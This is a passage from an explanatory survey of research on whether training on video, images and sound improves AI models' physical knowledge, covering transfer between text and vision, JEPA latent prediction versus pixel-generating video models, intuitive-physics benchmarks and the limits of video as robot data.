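An average over all tokens could still hide a gain in physical knowledge. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a physical fact that only video teaches, and knowing the fact cuts the penalty on that token from 3 to 1. The average penalty then falls by 0.002, which lowers perplexity from 13.6 to 13.57. Nobody would notice so small a change, even though the model had learned a lot about how objects fall and liquids spill.

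The network's design may also have limited how much training on video could improve its handling of text. Text and visual tokens shared attention layers but went through separate feed-forward layers, where researchers often say facts are stored, so some of what the network learned from video may have stayed in layers that its text tokens never used.

### Text helps vision more than vision helps text

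Transfer from text to images was easier to detect. Tong and colleagues trained networks on every combination of text and multimodal data, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each. For a fixed amount of multimodal data, more text improved image prediction and made generated pictures match their prompts better. Adding multimodal data to a fixed amount of text changed text performance very little. Part of this difference comes from the tests, because image prompts are written in words, while predicting web text requires no pictures.

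Varied data also helped with questions about pictures. A network trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions did worse than networks trained on 20 billion tokens of them and 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or even plain text.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) investigates which kinds of text have this effect. The researchers trained 16 small language models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law or literature. They then attached the same image encoder to every model and gave all of them the same further training with pictures. The models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or texts about subjects such as art and food did best on a group of tests covering spatial understanding, counting and visual puzzles.

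In further experiments, accuracy kept rising until reasoning-heavy text made up about three quarters of the training data. Text describing how things look also mattered, but a small amount was enough.

Perception depended less on the text and varied more with the choice of encoder. It suffered most when the researchers removed perception questions from the picture training. This fits the evidence that many errors arise in how a model extracts and uses visual detail. But perception and reasoning are hard to separate. The two groups of tests that Han and colleagues associate with perception had a correlation of only 0.37 across 105 models, and they classify object counting mainly as reasoning.

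The researchers also trained two larger models on a trillion tokens of text each. The one trained on more code, mathematics and academic text averaged 38.6% on the picture tests, compared with 37.3% for the other. It also predicted text better, so it may have scored higher simply because it was the better language model. Either way, some of a vision-language model's ability on pictures comes from its training on text.

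### Predicting the view from a moving robot

The strongest sign that models learn something about the physical world from general video comes from navigation. Tong and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts the next camera view could plan a robot's route to a place shown in a photograph. The planner proposes 120 sequences of movements, and the network predicts the view at the end of each. The planner then keeps the sequences whose final views look most like the photograph and refines them. The score is how far the chosen path departs from the true one.

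Networks trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of other data beat a network trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Ordinary video helped most, though captioned images and text also helped. Another experiment kept the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data, and a share of 1% was nearly as good as any larger one.

A plausible reason is that ordinary video already shows how a scene changes when the camera moves or turns, so the navigation data only has to teach the network which command goes with which movement. The network could also respond to commands unlike any in its navigation data, such as "get out of the shadow!", although the only evidence for this is examples, with no score.

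Predicting the view from a new position requires some grasp of a scene's layout, but not of weight, friction or what happens when two things touch. The experiment also tests the network's knowledge through predicted images, so it does not show that the network could answer a written question about the same scene any better.

### Why vision needs more data as models grow

For a fixed amount of computing, developers can train a larger model on less data or a smaller one on more. Tong and colleagues measured the best compromise for text and for images at several budgets. If C is the amount of computing, N the best number of parameters and D the best number of training tokens, they found for ordinary networks:

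| | Best model size | Best amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Text | N ∝ C^0.47 | D ∝ C^0.53 |
| Images | N ∝ C^0.37 | D ∝ C^0.63 |

Eliminating C gives the amount of data D that a model with N parameters needs. For text, D grows as N^(0.53/0.47) ≈ N^1.13, and for images as N^(0.63/0.37) ≈ N^1.70. The required ratio of visual data to text data therefore grows as about N^0.57. It is 100^0.57 ≈ 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion, and about 51 times as high for a model with a trillion.

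The difference is smaller in mixture-of-experts networks, whose data exponents are 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. By the same calculation, the ratio grows only about tenfold between 1 billion and 1 trillion active parameters (those used for a given token).

If these trends hold, a very large model could be well trained on text and badly undertrained on images, which would support the call for more visual data. But this conclusion requires a long extrapolation, because the comparisons between networks reach only about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and training a trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10²⁶. The exponents also describe how well a network predicts images, not how much visual data would improve its answers to written questions.

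### Written questions about the senses

In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions to test what models know about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. For example, models had to say whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back, and which fruit has the roughest skin. Across this and a second test, the study covered 30 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The comparisons between related models are still informative, because four of the vision-language models had a close text-only counterpart.

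| Text-only model → version with vision | All questions | Sight | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 38.25% → 41.64% | 32.60% → 35.25% | 52.38% → 57.63% |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 42.96% → 45.64% | 31.40% → 35.90% | 71.88% → 70.00% |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.36% → 51.00% | 39.85% → 41.70% | 73.13% → 74.25% |
| Qwen2-72B → Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.32% → 63.89% | 52.75% → 54.45% | 86.25% → 87.50% |
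| People | 86.00% | 85.20% | 88.00% |

The average gain was 2.32 points, and Yang and colleagues conclude that vision gave no clear advantage. But all four pairs improved, and they improved slightly more on questions about sight than on the rest. Vision may well help a little, but much less than increasing a model's size. The instruction-tuned text-only Qwen2 gained 14.5 points between its 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions. The highest score on questions about sight, 61.05%, came from Qwen-Max, a text-only model.

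Models also did far better on questions about senses they lacked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could take in images but could not touch, taste or smell, and it scored 60.00% on sight and 91.63% on the other senses. If missing sensory input were the main cause of wrong answers, it should have done better on sight. The scores probably differ because many of the sight questions require mentally rotating, folding or cutting a shape, while the taste questions often ask only which of four foods is the most bitter.

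Training on text helped one model more than vision did. GPT-4o-Mini's score rose from 58.21% to 79.29% after training on some of the questions, and most of its remaining errors were in spatial reasoning. Similar training did not significantly improve Qwen2 models, so the method does not work reliably.

The second test compared models' internal vectors for words. A model passes an item if its vector for a word such as "small" is closer to that of a synonym ("little") than to that of an opposite ("big"). BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest overall, at 72.21%, while its visual version scored 64.18%. But the caption-trained encoder CLIP scored highest on words for visual properties, with 75.37% against BERT's 70.44%. This hints that captioned pictures can shape the meanings of visual words. The test is rough, though, because models often failed it when the opposites were spelled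 alike, as with "sugarless" and "sugary".

### Do models with vision think of words more as people do?

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words on scales, such as how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by using their hands. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked four models from 2023 to rate about 4,400 words on the same scales. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities such as pleasantness, less close on the senses, and least close on bodily movement.

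GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. A scale's link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. These results are some of the best evidence that visual training affects what a model knows about words.

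This evidence is weaker than the 70% suggests, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its use of images. Xu and colleagues also measured, in standard deviations, how far each model's agreement with individual people fell short of people's agreement with one another. The shortfall for taste dropped from 2.79 for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4, the largest drop for any sense. Images are an unlikely cause, because ratings of taste have almost no correlation with ratings of vision. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, also performed about as well as GPT-4 in the paper's tests.

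A newer study, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), found no benefit. It asked 21 models which properties or situations come to mind for abstract words such as "justice". It sorted the answers into categories, such as the senses, feelings and word associations, and checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best correlation between a model and people was about 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Models relied too much on word associations and mentioned feelings too rarely.

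The study includes two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without vision. The versions with vision matched people slightly less well, by 0.019 at the smaller size and 0.100 at the larger. The text-only versions also did better when the models instead rated words on given scales, with correlations of 0.507 against 0.457 at the smaller size and 0.703 against 0.517 at the larger.

Training on images seems unlikely to cause such a large loss of word knowledge. Chlapanis and colleagues warn that the two versions may also differ in their text, training objectives and later tuning. Tuning is a plausible cause, because in a separate comparison models matched people better before instruction tuning than after it. Abstract words are also a poor test of what vision adds. The answers the models missed concerned emotions and inner states, which a photograph of a street or a kitchen does little to explain.

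### When a model has read as little as a child

Images are most likely to help when text is scarce. The training data of a model trained on trillions of words includes many statements that bananas are yellow, but a model trained on only as much text as a child encounters may have seen few or none. In 2024 Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas reported that visual grounding helps models learn word meanings when they have little data.

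BabyLM, a recurring competition to train models on about as many words as a child hears, has had less success with images. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) reports that most entries that used images failed to beat the organisers' own models, and that the organisers have since dropped the multimodal division. Captions were part of the problem, because their grammar varies little and further training on them sometimes made a language model's language worse.

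Bylinina avoided captions by supplying the visual information before any training on text. The name of the study refers to St Augustine, who described learning words as a child by watching adults point at things and name them. The method has three steps:

1. Take all the image regions that carry a given label, such as "banana", and run them through an encoder trained without text.
2. Average the results into a single vector, and use it as the model's starting vector for that word. Words without pictures start with random numbers, as usual.
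3. Train the model on about 10 million words of text, with no further pictures.

The pictures made no consistent difference to tests of grammar, but on a test of what objects are like, the models with visual starting vectors did better in all nine configurations, by 1.3 points on average. Bylinina then built a more specific test with pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", where the model should assign the first sentence a higher probability. On this test, the models with visual vectors led by 2.2 to 2.9 points across three runs, with the largest gain on colour. The effect is real but barely shows up on broad benchmarks.

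It is less clear that the pictured words caused the gain, because most of them are common words. After Bylinina adjusted for word frequency, pairs with pictured nouns gained 1.2 points and other pairs gained 1.0. In a follow-up, AI-generated pictures for 1,155 more words produced no further gain. But this was a poor test, because several words shared each generated scene and their vectors came out nearly identical.

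Knowledge of spatial relations did not benefit either, improving in only one of the nine configurations. The method could hardly have taught it, because cutting out a cup and averaging its features removes the information that the cup stood on a table to the left of a plate.

The gains are also small, even though this setting should favour pictures. The experiment by Tong and colleagues used roughly 50,000 times as much text, and at that scale text alone may have supplied most facts about the colours and materials of common things.

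### What about sound?

None of these experiments varied whether a model trained on sound. Tong and colleagues used an image encoder to process video frame by frame, so their networks received no sound from it. The studies do show that models learn a fair amount about sound from other sources.

Yang and colleagues' questions include 100 about loudness and pitch, such as whether fish makes more noise when it fries or when it steams. People got 88% right. On a sample of 20, GPT-4o-Mini got 15 right before practising in text and 17 afterwards. That sample is too small to show whether any gap remains, but the score leaves little room for audio training to improve such answers.

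In Xu and colleagues' word ratings for six senses, however, GPT-4 fell furthest short of people on hearing, where it had also improved least on GPT-3.5. Training on sound might help. But GPT-4 did much better on taste and smell without training in either, so a lack of direct experience cannot be the whole explanation.

Sound carries facts that writers seldom record. People can hear a bottle filling up, because the pitch rises as the air space above the water shrinks, and they can often tell from a knock whether a wall is hollow. These facts are easy to put into words, but the exact sound of a worn bearing or a sarcastic "thanks" is much harder to describe. A model trained on recordings could learn such things, but it wouldn't necessarily reason better about walls or bearings in writing as a result.

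Researchers can ask a model that accepts speech the same question aloud and in writing. If it answers correctly only in writing, it has the knowledge but fails to process the speech, much as a model may reason correctly from its own written counts but not from the picture. Equal scores in both forms would show that the model understands speech well, but not that it had learned anything about the world by listening. To test that, researchers would have to compare two models that differ only in their audio training, using written questions about things people learn by ear.

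### Why small differences prove little

The written tests suggest that images add almost nothing to a model's knowledge, but this result may partly reflect the kind of visual data that most of these models received. Yang and colleagues point out that vision-language models usually train on still images with short texts that describe only the surface of a scene. The caption "a woman pours tea" leaves out that the cup gets heavier, the stream thins as the pot empties and she will have to stop before the tea reaches the rim. A model that only has to produce the caption can ignore these details.

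Raw video avoids the problem of captions, but it can still miss fast events if too few frames are used. Tong and colleagues used one frame a second. A cup that slips off a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so more than half of such falls would take place entirely between two frames. Their network may have had little chance to learn about falling, even from a video with many falls in it.

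Written tests are biased toward text-only models, because the questions must concern things that people can put into words, and text-only models are strongest on those things. Yang and colleagues also used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to suggest questions, which people then selected and revised. A language model may be least likely to suggest the questions that would expose gaps in what language models know.

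Chance also affects the scores. With 1,400 questions and an accuracy near 50%, one model's score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the two models' errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a measured gain of 2.3 points would be compatible with a true gain of nearly 6 or a slight loss. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both models answer the same questions, but it is still too large to tell whether vision helps a little with one particular sense.

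Frontier models train on text and images together, and Chlapanis and colleagues note that they have no text-only counterparts. This is the most serious obstacle, because any effect on knowledge should be largest in the models with the most visual training, and outsiders cannot test those models by comparison. Researchers therefore rely on small open models, most of which had only a modest amount of visual training, added late.

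## Should a model predict pixels or abstract representations to learn physics?

Developers can train a model on uncaptioned video by hiding part of each clip and having the model predict what is missing. The model can predict either the missing frames themselves (pixel generation) or vectors that summarise them (latent prediction).

If producing realistic frames requires a model to learn how things fall and collide, existing video generators may already have much of the missing knowledge of physics. If it mostly teaches them textures and lighting, more video will help little unless developers change what the model predicts. LeCun, the best-known advocate of predicting abstract representations (latent prediction), proposed a design for it in 2022 called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

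### How latent prediction works

V-JEPA, Meta's JEPA model for video, learns from three-second clips of 16 frames each (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*).

1. The software hides several large blocks of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
2. A context encoder turns the visible part of the clip into vectors.
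3. A smaller network, the predictor, takes these vectors and the positions of the hidden patches, and outputs a vector for each hidden patch.
4. A target encoder processes the full clip and produces the actual vectors for the hidden patches.
5. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance between the predicted and actual vectors.

If f is the context encoder, p the predictor and f̄ the target encoder, the quantity to reduce is

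L = ‖p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. The model never has to reproduce a pixel.

### Why the training can collapse

This objective has a trivial solution. If both encoders gave the same vector for every video, such as all zeros, the predictor could output that vector too, and L would be zero even though the model had learned nothing. Pixel generation avoids this problem because a model cannot change the pixels it has to match.

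V-JEPA makes collapse less likely by not training the target encoder directly. After each step, the target encoder's weights θ̄ move slightly towards the context encoder's weights θ:

θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ.

With α = 0.998, the value at the start of training, the target encoder's weights close 0.2% of the gap to the context encoder's weights per step, and would need about 350 steps to close half of it. The target therefore changes slowly, and the context encoder can't quickly pull it towards a constant. This usually prevents collapse, but isn't guaranteed to. Garrido and colleagues stop training before the end of the planned schedule because the encoders can partly collapse when the learning rate becomes very small.

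*LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, replaces the moving average with a rule about how the vectors for different inputs must be spread out. They should form an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. A collapsed encoder violates this rule because its vectors have no spread. To enforce it, a term called SIGReg projects the vectors onto many random directions and compares each projection with a bell curve. If x₁, …, xₙ are the vectors' positions along one direction, the penalty is

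∫ |(1/n) Σⱼ exp(itxⱼ) − exp(−t²/2)|² exp(−t²/2) dt.

The sum describes how the positions are distributed, and exp(−t²/2) describes the bell curve in the same form. When the two match, the penalty is zero. If every vector is zero, the sum equals 1 for all t, and the penalty is √(2π) − 2√π + √(2π/3) ≈ 0.41. If the vectors all share some other value, the penalty is at least as large.

*LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to video. Its encoders matched or beat V-JEPA 2 at recognising objects and actions when trained on the same data for the same number of passes, and used 5.6 to 20.8 times less computing. But LeVJEPA learns by making the vector for a cropped view match the vector for the full view over the same stretch of time, not by filling in hidden parts of a clip or predicting later frames. It could therefore be excellent at recognition and still learn less about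 what happens next.

The theory is also in dispute. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that SIGReg does not produce the intended distribution in practice. The paper proposes a looser rule that reaches the same accuracy on a standard image test in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

### How a generator turns noise into frames

Most video generators use diffusion or a related method, flow matching. In flow matching, training mixes a real video with random noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the video, as in the experiments by Tong and colleagues. A diffusion model typically learns to predict the noise instead. To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the direction the network predicts. For example, if a pixel goes from −0.4 to 0.8, the direction is 1.2, which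 the software can cover in four steps of 0.3. A real generator updates the whole video at once, guided by a text prompt or earlier frames.

Working in steps lets the generator settle on one of several possible futures. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll to the left or right of a post. The first steps point towards an average of the two futures, but the emerging picture soon resembles one more than the other, and later steps complete that one. A network that has to predict the pixels in a single step instead minimises its average error by drawing two half-transparent balls.

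Experiments often use VideoMAE to represent pixel prediction. It hides most of a clip and reconstructs the missing pixels in a single step, so its failures are weak evidence about diffusion models. V-JEPA also predicts in a single step, as *VJEPA* (2026) points out, so it too can average over possible futures, although it averages vectors rather than pixels.

### What each method could miss

The usual argument for latent prediction is that nobody can predict some details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, but a pixel generator still has to draw them. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains that JEPA is meant to avoid this waste. JEPA's encoder can leave the leaves' exact positions out of its vectors and use the space for more predictable things, such as the path of a passing car. LeCun called predicting pixels a false problem at a 2026 conference, according to 雷峰网's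 *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report on his talk.

But the encoder may also discard something that matters later. The leaves show which way the wind is blowing, which a drone pilot would want to know. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), researchers could usually recover objects' positions from the models' vectors with errors of at most 7%, but errors for velocity ranged from 3% to 22%. Velocity errors were roughly 2 to 15 times as large for models that learned from images as for models that received the simulator's exact state. The image-trained models' predictions also deteriorated faster, until they were little better than assuming that nothing would change.

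A model that predicts pixels gets a training signal from every part of every frame, so it is less likely to ignore small details than a model that predicts abstract representations. But it does not necessarily learn the important details first. A ball may cover 1% of a street scene, and the model may reduce its error more by drawing the brick wall well than by predicting the ball's bounce correctly.

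Generators have another advantage: people can watch their predictions and notice if a cup falls through a table. A latent prediction is a list of numbers, which people can't inspect unless another network turns it into a picture. Some generators also let users explore the scenes they make. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) can produce up to a minute of high-resolution video along a camera path the user chooses, and can reconstruct a real scene in 3D from photographs. Like predicting the view from a moving robot, these tasks don't require understanding weight or friction.

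### How researchers measure surprise

Psychologists test infants' understanding of physics with a method called violation of expectation. An infant watches two similar events, one of them impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Infants who look longer at the impossible event probably expected something else. To test AI models, researchers replace looking time with prediction error, which they call surprise. A model passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video than for the possible one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

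| Kind of model | How researchers score a video |
|---|---|
| Latent prediction (V-JEPA) | Distance between the predicted vectors for later frames and the vectors of the actual frames |
| Single-step pixel prediction (VideoMAE) | Distance between the predicted and actual pixels |
| Diffusion generator | Error in predicting the noise that researchers have added to the video |
| Vision-language model | No surprise score; researchers ask which video is impossible |

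Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA chose correctly for 98% of pairs on IntPhys (a set of simple computer-generated scenes), 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly better than untrained networks. Even a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of unique video scored over 70% on every property that IntPhys tests.

V-JEPA did well on tests where objects vanished or changed shape, but on GRASP it was not significantly better than untrained networks at judging collisions or whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues think this may be because V-JEPA takes in only about five frames a second. They also suggest that a model may have to interact with objects to learn about such events.

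*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder with realistic scenes in which an obstacle or camera movement temporarily hides the object.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Vectors from a learned encoder | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Vectors from a learned encoder | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed frames, which it can turn back into pixels | 85.4% | 49.4% |
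| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels, in a single step | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% |

On the older test, the generator Cosmos scored within two points of V-JEPA 2. Training methods other than latent prediction can therefore produce a high score, and VideoMAE was a poor stand-in for generators.

On IntPhys 2, all the models scored close to chance. V-JEPA 2 did best, but each model's reported score was its best from about a dozen settings. On 344 held-out videos, with the settings already chosen, it beat VideoMAEv2 by 56.4% to 53.5%, a difference of ten videos. More data did not solve the problem. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), yet it did worse than V-JEPA on the original IntPhys.

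### Why surprise can be misleading

A model can expect the right thing and still fail such a test. Suppose that a ball has rolled behind a screen, and a single-step pixel model is sure that it will come out but not exactly when. In the next frame, the ball could be in any of five equally likely places. The model minimises its expected squared error by drawing a ball at 20% strength in each place. If an error of 1 means being completely wrong about one place, the two outcomes score:

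ball appears: (1 − 0.2)² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80

ball never appears: 5 × 0.2² = 0.20

The model's surprise is four times as high for the possible video as for the impossible one, even though it gave the ball an almost 100% chance of appearing. An encoder could avoid this problem by recording that a ball has come out but not its exact position. A generator could avoid it if researchers scored the probability of each video, because each of the five places has a probability of 20% and a missing ball has almost none.

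VideoMAE's low scores may therefore reflect the scoring method more than what the model learned. The comparison by Garrido and colleagues had other weaknesses. The models had trained on different data, and the researchers generally used whichever context length gave each model its best score on each property. The comparison was fair in one respect, because both V-JEPA and VideoMAE had trained to fill in hidden parts of clips rather than to predict the future.

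In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model's error in predicting noise as a proxy for the probability it assigns to a scene. They rendered possible and impossible versions of 12 kinds of scene, added the same noise to both, and counted a failure whenever the model's error was at least as high on the possible version. The best of 12 models failed in 43.6% of comparisons, where guessing would fail in 50%. It failed in 21.7% of comparisons on pendulums but 77.1% on waving cloth. A model that knew nothing about cloth should fail about half the time, so something other than physics must have made the impossible cloth easier to predict.

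Latent prediction has a similar problem. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

On average, V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform, so the model seemed to understand physics in one setting and get it backwards in the other. When Hristov and colleagues used a fixed surprise threshold to separate possible from impossible videos, accuracy was 53.9%, and they wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible. In another experiment, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, even though it did not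 make the events more plausible.

### What the models' vectors contain

Researchers can avoid the problems with surprise by training probes to detect impossible events from a model's internal vectors. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) does this for several versions of V-JEPA and VideoMAE and for LTX-Video, a diffusion generator. The results below come from its most powerful probe, a small network that can compare different moments in a clip.

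| Model | IntPhys 2 | Minimal Video Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 64.7% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (2026) | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 73.9% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 58.8% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 48.4% | 83.0% |

These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. For IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if both possible videos rank above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. For Minimal Video Pairs, the probe has to classify both videos in a pair correctly, which would happen one time in four. All the models' vectors therefore contain information that separates possible from impossible events.

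VideoMAE has the highest score on IntPhys 2, which is consistent with the suspicion that pixel error misses some of what models like VideoMAE learn. But only 51 scenes were available for the final test, and V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of nearly 12 points across runs, so the ranking is uncertain. On the second test, which has 989 pairs, V-JEPA leads VideoMAE by a small margin and LTX-Video by a larger one.

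The generator's disadvantage depends on the probe. With a simple linear probe, LTX-Video did about as well as the best of the other models on IntPhys 2 and slightly better than all of them on Minimal Video Pairs. The models also differed in size and training data, so the study can't isolate the effect of what they were trained to predict. A generator whose vectors distinguish possible from impossible events may still produce impossible videos.

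### Can generators predict real events?

An early experiment suggested that video generators copy their training data. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained diffusion models on simulated videos of moving and colliding balls. The models predicted motion accurately within the range of speeds and sizes in their training data but failed outside it. They tended to imitate the most similar training example, and making them larger did not fix this. These were small models from two years ago, but the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data.

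Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), tests video generators on footage of real events involving liquids, solids, light, magnetism and heat. The generator receives a description and either a three-second opening or only its last frame, then produces the next five seconds. The score combines four measures of how closely the generated video matches the real one, including where and when things moved. A score of 100 means it matches as well as a second recording of the same event would.

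Scores have risen quickly. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 10.0 for OpenAI's first Sora and 42.3 for Sora 2, both given a single frame. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's model of the same name reached 43.8 in June 2026, also with a single frame.

Some of the remaining errors come from missing information, because a single frame of a ball in mid-air does not show how fast it is moving. The generator MAGI-1 scored 29.8 when given one frame and about 55 when given the full three seconds of video.

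The same study provides some of the best evidence for latent prediction. Its method, WMReward, has a generator produce 16 videos and keeps the one that V-JEPA 2 scores as least surprising.

| Method of choosing among 16 videos | Change for Wan2.2 | Change for Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | +6.1 | +4.1 |
| VideoMAE | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (a vision-language model) | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The Physics-IQ score depends on what really happened, so V-JEPA 2 could not improve it just by favouring videos that matched its own predictions. A version of the method that also steers the generator as it works achieved the best result, 62.0 with three seconds of video. VideoMAE's pixel error may still be a poor measure of what the model has learned, but V-JEPA 2's surprise was clearly more useful here.

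This is compatible with the failure Hristov and colleagues found. To choose among 16 continuations of the same scene, V-JEPA 2 has to be right only somewhat more often than chance, and much of the distortion in its surprise scores is the same for all 16. Training a generator to minimise surprise is riskier because the generator may do so without improving its physics. *PhysForce* (2026), which uses V-JEPA's error as a training reward, therefore screens out videos that are static, move too much or look degraded.

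The gains also show that the generators could already produce more accurate videos than they usually did. Cosmos 3's score rose from 43.8 to 48.9 with the same kind of selection. Part of the error therefore comes from how developers use these models rather than from what the models learned.

*Apple-π* (2026) found that generators generally do worse when several physical laws apply in turn. For example, if a ball rolls off a table, falls and then hits a block, an error in its speed at the edge carries over into the fall and the collision. Generators also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, even though the laws were the same.

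*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) makes the broader claim that video generators could become general-purpose tools for vision, much as language models did for text, because Google's Veo 3 can attempt many visual tasks it was not specifically trained to do. But the study treats Veo and the component that rewrites its prompts as one system, so some of the reasoning may not come from the video model. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Veo 3 was good at keeping short scenes coherent but weak at long chains of cause and effect and at strict geometry. They judged it unreliable as a reasoner on its own.

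### The two methods are converging

Most modern generators predict compressed vectors rather than raw pixels. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress video and restore it, turns the frames into vectors and later turns the generator's predicted vectors back into frames. Bordes and colleagues still count Cosmos as a pixel model because its vectors have to preserve enough detail to restore the picture. JEPA's vectors only have to be predictable and avoid collapse.

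Google's interactive model Genie works similarly. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), Genie's developers first train an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct video, then train a second part to predict the next vectors from the current ones and a latent action.

Some recent systems combine the two methods more closely. Tong and colleagues, for example, trained a network that used flow matching to generate the vectors of a separately trained image encoder. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared generators using vectors that could be decoded into the original frames equally well but came from different kinds of training. Vectors learned through latent prediction produced the videos that looked most like the real ones in every condition. The advantage was largest when the generator took only two steps from noise to video.

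*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) borrows in the other direction by combining a JEPA with flow matching, though it uses flow matching to generate a robot's actions rather than its view.

These hybrids weaken both original arguments. A generator can work with vectors that leave out some unpredictable detail, and developers can train a latent model to keep enough detail in its vectors to reconstruct a picture. Developers still have to decide how much detail to keep, and the right amount may differ between a robot that has to catch a ball and a program that labels videos.

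### What LeCun's company has published

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is betting on latent prediction. It has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Pascale Fung, one of its researchers, argued at a conference in July 2026 that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative world models, as 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁* reports.

AMI Labs has published some of its research. *LeVJEPA* lists the company as an affiliation for LeCun and two other authors, and its code and models are public. But it tests how well its encoders recognise objects, actions and motion, not whether they can tell possible events from impossible ones. The main evidence that JEPA models learn physics still comes from V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his colleagues developed at Meta.

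AMI Labs does not appear to have released a large world model of its own. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article, names the company as a leading example of secrecy in the field. Outsiders therefore can't check whether its unpublished models do better on IntPhys 2 than V-JEPA 2 did.

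## Can ordinary video replace data from robots acting in the world?

A robot has to choose its movements as well as predict what will happen next, but most video contains no record of the commands that produced the movements it shows. Developers usually collect such records by teleoperation, a slow and expensive process in which a person steers the robot remotely while software stores the commands. The internet holds millions of hours of video, but Hoque, Huang and colleagues point out in *EgoDex* (2025) that no collection of similar size exists for skilled hand movements. If ordinary video could replace robot data, developers would have far more material for embodied training.

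### What a film of someone opening a jar leaves out

Suppose a robot has to open a stiff jar after training on thousands of videos of people doing it. The videos show where to put the hands and which way to turn the lid, but not how hard to squeeze. If a thumb and finger press on opposite sides of a lid of radius r, each with force N, the largest twisting force (torque) they can apply before they slip is

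T = 2μNr,

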